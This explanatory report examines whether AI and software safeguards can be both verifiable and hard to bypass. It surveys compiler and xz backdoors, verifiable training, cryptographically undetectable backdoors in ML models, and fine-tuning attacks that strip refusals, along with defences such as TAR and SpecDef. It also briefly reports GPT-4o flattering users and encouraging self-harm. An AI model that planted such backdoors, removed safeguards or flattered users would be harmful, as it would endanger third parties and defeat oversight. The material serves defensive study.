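# Transparency and control in software release, and whether safeguards can be both verifiable and impossible to bypass

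## What do transparency and control mean when software is released?

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that a trained person can read and edit. A tool called a compiler translates it into a compiled program, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run directly but that people find very hard to read. A developer who wants others to use the software can release the source code, release only the compiled program, or keep both and let users send requests over the internet to the developer's own machines. This choice, called the release model, largely determines how much of the system outsiders can inspect (its transparency) and how far the developer can still decide what happens to it (control).

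Developers of AI models face the same choice, but the central part of a model is a collection of numbers, called weights, that no person writes. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model does well on a large body of examples. The weights determine what the model does. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion of them, in a 60.8-gibibyte file that would fit on an ordinary external drive. Training took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, but running the model takes one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

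Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training, and it can teach a model specialist vocabulary or make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. It is the most common way to make one model from another on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads there to models fine-tuned on worked examples.

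### The main release models

Open source offers the most transparency and control. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), a licence qualifies only if it lets everyone read, change and pass on the source code, and it may not bar any field of use, including business and genetic research. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a statement of the closely related free software movement, requires that these permissions be irrevocable. Under its definition, a program that arbitrarily rejects some user input can still be free software, because users may publish a version without the "arbitrary nuisance code". The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that blocks certain requests, so the licence gives users the right to remove it.

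When a developer releases a compiled program, users get a working copy but not the source code. Specialists can take the copy apart and even alter it, but this is slow. The developer can stop selling or updating the program, but copies already in use generally keep working unless they must contact a server to start.

The most open AI models are fully transparent. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models whose developers publish the weights, the training data and the training pipeline, meaning the code and documentation that show how the weights were produced from the data. Examples are OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, and the Swiss model Apertus. A model can still qualify if its developer holds back a small share of the data. Many more of the well-known models are only open-weight, including Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek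 V4. Anyone can download and run these, but the developer keeps the data and training code. As with a compiled program, nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. Weights are easier to alter, however, because fine-tuning does not require understanding what the individual numbers do.

A hosted system runs on the provider's machines, and users receive only its outputs. Webmail works this way, and so do OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude models. The provider can withdraw such a system within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21pm on 12 June 2026. The same day, it announced that it was disabling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. On 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week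 government standoff* that global access to Fable 5 had returned. The episode also shows that anyone who can give a developer orders can direct how it uses its control over a hosted system.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. It acknowledged in the model card that once the weights are out, it can neither add protections nor revoke access.

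| Release model | Who holds the code or weights | Whose machine runs it | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Everyone | The user's | Anyone | Nobody |
| Compiled program | The developer holds the source, users hold the program | The user's | The developer; users only with difficulty | The developer can end distribution, but rarely reaches existing copies |
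| Fully transparent AI model | Everyone, including data and training code | The user's, or one the user rents | Anyone, by fine-tuning, or by retraining at great expense | Nobody |
| Open-weight model | Everyone holds the weights, the developer alone the rest | The user's, or one the user rents | Anyone, by fine-tuning | Nobody |
| Hosted system | The provider | The provider's | The provider | The provider, at any time |

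### The trade-off argument

The table suggests that transparency and control conflict, and there is an argument that they must. Safeguards are the parts or properties of a system meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. To check for themselves that a safeguard exists and works, outsiders need the whole system, including every line of code or every weight. But anyone who has the whole system and full control of the computer it runs on can delete the part that enforces the safeguard, or fine-tune the model until the safeguard fades. The developer can prevent this only by withholding the code, a secret key, or the machine on which the system runs, and outsiders cannot inspect what is withheld. On this argument, every release therefore gives up either transparency or control.

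Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, show how an obvious compromise between transparency and control fails. Suppose a developer publishes a model inside a wrapper that requires a signed permit before each answer. An attacker can see all the code, so they can remove the permit check and use the original model. The team calls the dilemma a "fundamental technical limitation" of today's infrastructure, rather than a business decision, and proposes a scheme, also named OML, to overcome it. An earlier analysis, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), listed five properties that set open models apart: broader access, greater scope for customising, the ability to run them locally, the developer's inability to take them back, and the developer's inability to monitor their use. People like the first three and worry about the last two, but all five come from users having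 their own copy.

The argument is hard to fault for a published model on a computer that its user fully controls. It is weaker as a general law, because "transparency" and "control" each cover several things that don't always occur together.

Transparency can mean letting outsiders see a system's design (its source code, training data and methods), examine the delivered copy (the file that reached them), or observe live operation (what is running on the machine that answers a given request). A company can publish all the code for its messaging server while users still can't tell whether the server runs that code today. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop knows exactly which file produces the answers but nothing about the data used to train it. For some users, live operation matters most. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA,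 a forum for people who run AI models on their own hardware, and found that some members had turned to local models partly because hosted ones changed without notice. One reported that unannounced updates had broken their workflows.

Hashes and digital signatures are good tools for checking the delivered copy. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file by a fixed public procedure. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and for modern procedures nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a developer posts the hash of a set of weights, anyone who downloads them, from any source, can recalculate the hash and compare. A digital signature adds proof of origin. Only the developer's private key can produce a valid signature for the file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which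 the developer publishes. Zingg and colleagues describe an attacker who posts a tampered version of a popular model on a look-alike website. Comparing hashes exposes the swap, though not every user compares them. A match proves only that the file is the one the developer published. The file may still be harmful, and users of an AI model still cannot tell whether the published data really produced it.

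Control divides too, into control over copying, over modification and over use. Once a file is public, the developer has in practice lost control over copying. Control over modification can survive publication. Some devices run only those versions of a program that the manufacturer has approved, a practice that the GNU Project calls "tivoization" and condemns. The source code of such a program may be entirely public, and the owner of the device still cannot run a changed version on it. Here a transparent design and firm control coexist in an ordinary commercial product, because the computer is not under its owner's full control, as the trade-off argument assumes. (The owner can of course run the changed version on some other machine, which for many safeguards is all that an attacker needs.)

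Control over use often rests on law alone. *Economies of Open Intelligence* documents a shift on Hugging Face from licences that permit any use to licences with an acceptable-use policy, a list of things that users promise not to do. These licences are not open source under the Open Source Initiative's rule against restricting fields of use, even where the weights are free to download. They give the developer grounds to sue over a breach, but they don't prevent someone from breaking the policy while running the model offline, where the developer would be unlikely to find out.

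The argument also has a gap in that it treats all outsiders alike. The people who inspect a system need not be the people who might abuse it. An auditor, for example, can read the code in a locked room and leave without a copy.

### Two tests for a safeguard

A safeguard is verifiable if an outsider can establish that it is both present and running without relying on the developer's word. For example, a developer might publish a model together with a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers. Anyone can confirm that the filter is in the package, but Casper and colleagues point out that whoever holds the model can switch such a filter off with trivial effort. If a company builds a service on the package, its customers therefore do not know whether the filter is still on.

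A safeguard is unbypassable if a stated adversary, under stated assumptions, can neither remove it by altering the system nor get around it while it is still in place. One way to get around a safeguard is a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse.

Calling a safeguard "impossible to bypass" means nothing unless the adversary and the assumptions are specified. A model's refusals may stop a casual user but not a patient one, and even refusals that withstand every known prompt may fail after an afternoon of fine-tuning. Zingg and colleagues distinguish four adversaries: a user who can only type inputs, an outsider who plants poisoned training data or circulates tampered copies, a malicious employee, and a developer that is dishonest as an organisation. A dishonest developer can leave the safeguard out, so resistance to jailbreaks gives no protection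 against it.

Even for one kind of adversary, the chance of bypassing a safeguard depends on how many attempts they get. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past current safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If we simplify by assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would get past the same safeguard roughly 7% of the time with one attempt and about 97% of the time with fifty.

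Cryptographers deal with this by writing the limits into the definition. Cheng and colleagues define security this way for a published model that needs the owner's permission for each answer. Their attacker sees everything in the model, may obtain *N* authorised answers, and has computing time *t*. The attacker wins by building a stand-alone copy that, without permission, answers a new question about as well as the original. The scheme is secure if every such attacker wins with probability at most *ε*, a small number that depends on *t* and *N*. They also prove that no scheme of this type is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, so even in theory, no such scheme can be called impossible to bypass without qualification.

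AI companies qualify their claims less precisely. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. It added that every safeguard in the industry has narrower jailbreaks, that universal ones would probably be found eventually, and that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any provider today.

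### Protective and restrictive safeguards

Safeguards can be protective or restrictive, depending on whom they serve. A web browser's warning that a page contains malware is a protective safeguard. It serves the user, who has good reason to keep it. A restrictive safeguard limits the user to protect other people, as when an AI model refuses to help make a weapon, and the user may want to remove it.

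This difference explains why experience with ordinary software carries over poorly to models. If researchers find a flaw in the browser's warning, the developer publishes a patch and users install it out of self-interest. Zingg and colleagues observe that each installation leaves attackers one fewer target. If the flaw is in the model's refusals, the would-be weapon maker has no reason to install the patch, and the eventual victims are no safer if a million well-meaning users install it. The trade-off argument therefore has force for restrictive safeguards but little for protective ones, since a developer can publish everything and users will keep a protective safeguard because they want it.

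People other than criminals also want restrictions removed. Forum members in the study by Lee and colleagues called the filters of commercial models "paternalistic", compared a model made safe in this way to "a dull knife that can't cut", and used "uncensored" versions for horror stories and erotic role-play. These are enthusiasts on a single forum, so the study doesn't show how common their views are among users at large. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Someone who plans to do harm can use a version made for fiction without having the skill to make one.

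The same safeguard can be protective in one setting and restrictive in another. A bank that uses an open-weight model for customer service wants the model to refuse dangerous requests, since a scandal would hurt the bank. OpenAI expects some businesses to go further and add their own safeguards to gpt-oss to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products. The model's refusals are protective for the bank and restrictive for a customer trying to misuse the chatbot, but that customer has no access to the weights and can only try to persuade the model to comply.

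## Does publishing everything let outsiders verify what they run?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle because people can replace a leaked key in seconds, but not a leaked design. A developer who follows it can publish the whole design without weakening the system. The separate claim that publishing makes a system stronger comes from the open-source movement, which argues that with enough independent reviewers, or "many eyes", somebody will find every bug.

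The evidence is mixed on whether opening code to many reviewers makes it more secure. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities, and they point to flaws that went unnoticed in open code for years. Publishing code lets people review it, but someone with the time and skill still has to do so. Even a thorough review helps users only if the program on their computers was built from the source code that the reviewers read.

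### The gap between source and program

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, shows how wide this gap can be. It describes a trick with the compiler for the C programming language. That compiler is itself written in C, so programmers need the existing compiler to produce each new version.

Thompson first added code to the compiler's source that recognized the Unix login command. Whenever the compiler processed that command, it added a backdoor, a hidden function that only someone with the right secret can trigger. The secret was a password he chose, which worked for every account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted the addition, so Thompson added a second piece of code that recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces. He then compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler,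 and deleted both pieces from the source. From then on, the installed compiler reinserted them whenever somebody compiled the clean compiler source. A reviewer could read all the source code for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and that the trick would work in any program that handles other programs, down to the microcode inside a processor.

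Forty years later, an attacker exploited a simpler gap in xz, a compression package at the core of many Linux systems. As Malka (2025) recounts in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, someone using the name Jia Tan spent three years making useful contributions and winning the maintainer's trust. Jia Tan then hid most of a backdoor in the project's public repository, inside compressed test files, where unreadable data looks normal. The script that unpacked this material and built it into xz was not in the repository but only in the release tarballs, the source archives that maintainers prepare for each new version and that many Linux distributions build from. On Debian and some other systems, the remote-login program ssh loads xz's library indirectly, so the backdoor would have let the holder of a particular key run commands on those machines.

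Andres Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor by accident while tracing a delay in ssh logins, which had slowed from about 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, to xz. When Freund's *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) appeared on 29 March, mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions had adopted the affected releases. Openness helped with the diagnosis, since Freund could point to the exact changes that had introduced the test files. But nobody had reported the backdoor from reading the repository, and it is not clear that moving the script into the repository would have changed this. In *New supply-chain security tool*, sent to a mailing list about reproducible builds, Adrian posted the malicious file and asked whether readers would have found the harmful part without knowing that something was hidden in it.

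### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds let an outsider check that a program came from its published source. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer publishes the source code with a record of the build environment, including the exact version of the compiler, the libraries and the settings.
2. The developer compiles the source and distributes the resulting program.
3. An outsider downloads the same source and recreates the environment on their own machine.
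4. The outsider compiles the source. Both builds must avoid anything that varies from one run to the next, such as writing the current time into the file.
5. The outsider calculates the hash of their own program and the hash of the distributed one, and compares the two.

If the hashes match, the published source produces the distributed program in that environment, and nobody has to take the developer's word for it. If they differ, either somebody tampered with the program or the build process still varies in some harmless way, and someone has to find out which. Not every user needs to rebuild the program, because anyone who does could expose a developer who shipped an altered version.

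The method checks only the step from source to program. According to Malka, xz builds reproducibly, and anyone who had rebuilt it from the malicious tarball would have got the same malicious program with the same hash. Honest tarballs often differ from the repository because maintainers add manuals and ready-made configuration scripts, so a difference between the two is not enough to show tampering. Malka therefore proposes building the program twice, once from the tarball and once from the repository, and treating any difference between the two programs as a warning. The PostgreSQL database project has made the tarball itself reproducible. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) argues for checking tarballs against the repository because auditors have limited time and should spend it on the actual source code.

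Thompson's compiler would also pass the five steps, since both parties would use the same corrupted compiler and get the same corrupted result. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), David A. Wheeler addressed this problem by using a second compiler to check the first.

In the simplest case, the suspect compiler A is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code, S, with itself. The tester first compiles S with an unrelated compiler, T, to produce a new compiler, X. X and A contain different bytes because T translates differently, but if A is a faithful translation of S, they do the same job. The tester then compiles S again, this time with X. The result should be identical to A, because compilers that do the same job produce the same output from the same input. If A contains Thompson's additions, the second result lacks them and the comparison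 fails.

Wheeler proved the method correct under stated assumptions, including that the suspect compiler always gives the same output for the same input and that T can compile S. He demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted. T may even be malicious, as long as it contains nothing that affects this particular test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can choose T after the attack. Passing the test shows only that reading the source is a valid way to learn what the compiler does, not that the compiler is harmless. In 2016, for example, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled.

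### Why the analogy weakens for AI models

With enough effort, outsiders can trace an ordinary program back to text that a trained person can read. Zingg and colleagues argue that outsiders can't do this even with a fully transparent AI model, and they name four differences between such models and open-source software.

Outsiders have only a limited ability to confirm that a set of weights came from the published data and pipeline. They would have to train the model again, which very few organisations can afford, and the new weights would almost certainly differ from the old ones.

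The published material is also hard to interpret. The weights are unreadable, and the training data is too vast to inspect in depth, even with automated tools. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. If reviewers find some, they may be unable to prove who was responsible, because the developer could have unknowingly collected them from a public website. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the data, and the content at those addresses can change after training. Many "open" datasets also contain text generated by a less transparent model, and a model trained on that text can pick up the other model's traits.

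A model is harder to patch than ordinary software, where a fix usually changes a few lines of code and reaches users through an established update system. Light repairs, such as further training on safe answers, are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw better. The dependable remedy is retraining from scratch, which is expensive. Even then, the update may not work with copies that users have already fine-tuned.

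Finally, a flawed model often harms third parties, who are not protected when other people install patches. Zingg and colleagues conclude that developers must assume attackers will tamper with a model, and test it accordingly before release.

Their comparison of what users must trust shows how far full transparency gets:

| | Closed model | Fully transparent model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
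| What users must take on trust | That the service runs the advertised model, that training was safe and added nothing malicious, and that updates will not change the behaviour | That the weights came from the published data and pipeline, that the data hides no backdoor, and that any models used to generate data were sound | In principle little; in practice, that the review was adequate and that the build tools, signing keys and other components are sound |
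| What users can check | Answers to prompts, benchmark scores, signs that the provider has swapped the model | All of these, plus file hashes, the data, the code, activity inside the model, and parts of the training | File hashes, signatures, reproducible builds, the code itself, tests and formal proofs |
| What a dishonest developer must get past | Users' complaints and any required evaluations or audits | The same, plus inspection of the published data, code and weights | Code reviewers, tests and scans of the build |

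Full transparency reduces how much users have to take on trust. They can search the training data for benchmark questions, for example, to see whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers. They can also review the training code as they would any other software, which matters because some models on Hugging Face have shipped with malicious loading scripts. But users still have to take the developer's word that the weights came from that data. Zingg and colleagues doubt the argument that openness alone keeps developers honest, since a developer has little to fear from a check that nobody can carry out.

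### Linking the weights to the training data

Two training runs on the same data give different weights because computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

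Training involves an enormous number of such sums. A graphics chip splits each long sum among thousands of parallel units and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Chips also differ in how they round a multiplication followed by an addition, how they treat numbers very close to zero, and which random numbers they produce from the same starting value, or seed. Each training step begins with the weights that the previous step produced, so tiny differences carry forward. The "deterministic mode" in standard software guarantees identical results only on the same machine. Comparing hashes is therefore useless, because even two honest runs produce different files.

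Proof-of-learning, which researchers proposed in 2021, requires results to match within a tolerance rather than exactly. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records the data used between saves. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training, and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. The tolerance has to allow for honest rounding differences, which also leaves some room for cheating. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that the method could miss a backdoor, since an attacker needs only a few examples to plant one.

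Verifiable re-execution removes the tolerance by making the arithmetic repeat exactly. The company Gensyn demonstrated this at full scale with OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that it trained on 400 billion tokens (fragments of words) using 48 H100 chips. Gensyn published the final weights, the full dataset, the training code, the state of the model after every 100 steps, a tool for auditing the run, and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Each step updates the weights once, using a batch that held 4.7 million tokens for most of the run.

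Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes every chip add in the same order, round at the same points and treat tiny numbers the same way. A single published seed determines the order of the data, however many machines take part. To check a step, an auditor starts from the model's state just before it and reconstructs the exact batch. The auditor's machine computes each of the 48 chips' shares in turn, combines the results in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and hashes the outcome. If the hash matches the published one, the step happened as declared. The auditor can run this check on an ordinary processor, an Apple computer or a consumer Nvidia card.

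A verifier needs a moderate amount of computing to check one step and a very large amount to check the whole run. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, which is equivalent to about 22 minutes on a single H100 and much longer on a laptop. Since Gensyn saved the model only every 100 steps, checking a step between saves presumably also means replaying the steps since the last save. At the cluster's pace, the entire run would occupy one H100 for more than three and a half years.

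Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to certify different steps. Together, the volunteers would have to check nearly every step, because someone who checks a random 1% has a 99% chance of missing a single corrupted one, and one batch can easily hold a few poisoned documents. Anyone who relies on the volunteers must also either trust that they reported honestly or repeat their work.

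Gensyn's training also ran about five times slower than with standard software. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much data as Ai2 used for the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. Zingg and colleagues consider verifiable training workable at around a billion weights but not yet efficient enough for the largest models. Two alternatives would let the verifier avoid repeating the training: zero-knowledge proofs of training, which still require too much computation for developers, and attested training, in which secure hardware certifies the run.

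A successful audit would show that OPEN-1B came from the declared data, but not that the data is harmless. A backdoor planted among the 332 million documents would pass every check. The audit also depends on RepOps, a library that Gensyn supplies but describes as proprietary. An auditor who distrusts Gensyn would want an independent version, for the same reason that Wheeler wanted a second compiler. The published run covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in later stages, which would need their own audit.

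### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Training is hard to check, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that examining the finished weights instead also has limits. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get whatever decision it wants on any application by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

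One of their theorems covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the answers. It applies to every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as most of modern cryptography does. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal decision. Without the company's private key, no feasible amount of testing will trigger the backdoor. Even someone who has the weights cannot find an input that triggers it, but they might notice the signature check, and the theorem does not rule that out.

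Another theorem covers a bank that has everything, including the weights and the training data. It concerns a simple kind of network with a single hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the first layer at random and fits only the output layer to the data. For each hidden unit, an honest trainer draws a random vector *y* and a random shift *z* between 0 and 1. The dishonest trainer draws *y* in the same way but sets

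*z* = γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1),

where *s* is the secret key, ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ is a single number calculated from the two vectors, γ is a fixed scale and *e* is a little random noise. Without *s*, these shifts look completely random. Someone who knows *s* can adjust an input so that every hidden unit changes sign, which reverses the decision. The company follows the prescribed algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting this would require an efficient solution to certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on the difficulty of the same problems.

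The proof with full access has a narrow scope. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden pattern survives further training, and anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out the key. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended undetectability to a restricted class of deeper networks. They also reported that in the 2022 lattice construction, an attacker without the key can outdo the one who planted the backdoor. None of these proofs covers a large language model trained in the usual way.

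Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a result that favours defenders when an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model the secret rule for what counts as a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training. This helps after an incident, when examples of the trigger have come to light, but it doesn't help anyone discover that a backdoor exists.

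Inspecting weights can expose a carelessly hidden backdoor, but it cannot prove in general that a model has none. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is itself a classifier, so a dishonest developer could offer one that passes every test outsiders run and still lets through any request carrying the right signature. A little retraining would not reliably remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that standard further training leaves unchanged. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

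Checking the training process avoids having to search the weights, provided that the check covers the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove they were drawn fairly, or several parties could generate them jointly, in which case only one party needs to be honest. OPEN-1B's initial weights come from a fixed generator and the seed 42, which is a partial safeguard because it leaves Gensyn little freedom to hide a pattern in them. Zingg and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for the data, in which a developer publishes a hash of the whole dataset before a public source of randomness selects which parts to use and in what order. A developer who wanted to plant a backdoor would then have to add more poisoned examples to be sure that enough were selected, which might make them easier to find.

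## Can a safeguard survive in a model that anyone can download and change?

Fine-tuning can remove the refusals from most open-weight models in a few training steps, so even perfect verification of a model's training would leave outsiders unsure how a particular copy behaves. Researchers have responded by trying to raise tamper resistance, the effort needed to remove a safeguard when you have the model's weights. No developer can make this effort infinite, because anyone with enough data and computing power can train a new model without safeguards. The realistic aim is to make removing a safeguard take a good share of the effort needed to train that new model.

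### Declining to answer and not knowing the answer

A model may withhold dangerous help because it has learned to refuse, or because it never learned the relevant facts. Developers usually rely on refusal. They train the model on an enormous body of text, which teaches it virology among other subjects, and then train it much more briefly to refuse certain requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research on why this is fragile. The later training rarely changes the model's underlying abilities but tends to add a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training can bring them back.

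Some developers instead try to delete knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether the knowledge is gone or only blocked. To distinguish the two, O'Brien and colleagues took models in which they had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology and trained them further on encyclopedia text about other subjects. The suppression quickly stopped working. The models could not have learned the missing facts from that text, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Models that had never been trained on the hazardous material did not gain this knowledge from the same text.

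### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in which the developer simulates attacks on the model before releasing it. The paper assumes an attacker who has the weights and limited compute, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. It does not cover jailbreaks, or attackers who could use a significant fraction of the compute that originally trained the model.

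The developer starts by adding an ordinary safeguard. In each round of TAR, the computer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material, and measures how dangerous the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights in the direction that would have left the attacked copy safer. A second measurement guards against ruining the model in the process, since a model full of random numbers would also be perfectly safe. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

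λ₁ · E[*T*(attack(*θ*))] + λ₂ · *K*(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, *T* measures how dangerous they are, and E is the average over many attacks. *K* rises if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text, or if its internal activity on that text drifts from what it was before. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness. It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how a small change in *θ* would alter the outcome of a whole attack, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

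Much depends on the choice of *T*. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results from rewarding the developer when the attacked copy was uncertain, spreading its guesses about the next word as evenly as possible, than when it made large errors in predicting dangerous text. When they rewarded errors, the copies made huge errors for the first few steps of the attack and then recovered. When they rewarded uncertainty, the simulated attacker eventually made no headway at any point in the attack.

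The team tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps. It did less well in a later test. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the steps needed to get a Llama model with 8 billion weights to correctly answer more than 60% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They attacked the TAR version under five conditions. It lasted all 510 steps under one condition but failed under the other four after an average of 66 to 126 steps. An attacker can try all five and keep the best result, so TAR should be judged by its weakest performance.

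### How existing defences compare

Defences tend to look strong when their inventors choose the attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers defeat the best defences in several hundred. The paper presents a public toolkit that runs the same attacks on every model.

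The main experiment covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. The experiment tested nine kinds of tampering, ranging from well-meant further training on harmless data to deliberate training on harmful material and interference with the model's internal signals while it runs. Software tried 40 variants of each attack on each model.

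Hossain and colleagues scored the tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They then took the variant with the highest score, provided it had lost no more than 10% of its result on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, an attack can seem successful even if it has badly damaged the model's general abilities. One Qwen model became very compliant while its result on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

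Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The unhardened models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no better protected in preliminary tests, where those with 32 and 70 billion weights scored 0.88 and 0.93.

Among the hardened versions, TAR limited the damage most, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it also greatly reduced the model's general ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original, though about 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. CRL, a method that disrupts the internal patterns behind harmful answers, preserved the model's ability and reduced the average harm after innocent further training from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made no difference against deliberate attacks.

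The team also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Careful tuning helped against a much weaker attack. For instance, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07.

Partial defences may still be worth having for protective safeguards. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own customer letters can weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and a defence that survives accidental damage would help. TamperBench tested only defences based on refusal, so its results provide little evidence about models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

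### Making further training slow

Rosati and colleagues took a different approach with SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. Training lowers a model's error through many small changes to the weights. If the error reacts sharply to a small change, each step must be tiny to avoid overshooting and ruining the model. Curvature measures this sharpness. If *L* is the highest curvature, the largest safe step is about 1/*L*, and even the best method of the standard type needs a number of steps that grows with the square root of *L*. SpecDef raises *L* enormously without changing the model's answers.

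A toy model shows how a model can be altered so that its answers stay the same but further training disrupts it. Suppose the model has one layer, which multiplies its input by 3. We can replace that layer with two, one that multiplies by 30,000 and one that multiplies by 0.0001, without changing any answers. Now suppose training adds 0.001 to one of these numbers. In the original model, 3 becomes 3.001 and the answers hardly change. In the altered model, if the smaller number changes, 0.0001 becomes 0.0011 and the model multiplies its input by 33.

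In a real model, SpecDef selects a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values (the most each layer can stretch an input) by a number α, and inserts layers that compensate. This took under 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights. With α at 10,000, an 8-billion-weight Llama model collapsed under all five attack conditions before it could relearn the hazardous biology. Training steps small enough to avoid the collapse would be lost to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Before any attack, the model scored within about one percentage point of the original on general tests.

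However, SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including the legitimate kind that draws many people to open weights. Rosati and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who recognises the alteration can reverse it. They did not try to disguise it, because they had proved that even a disguised version would fail against a capable attacker.

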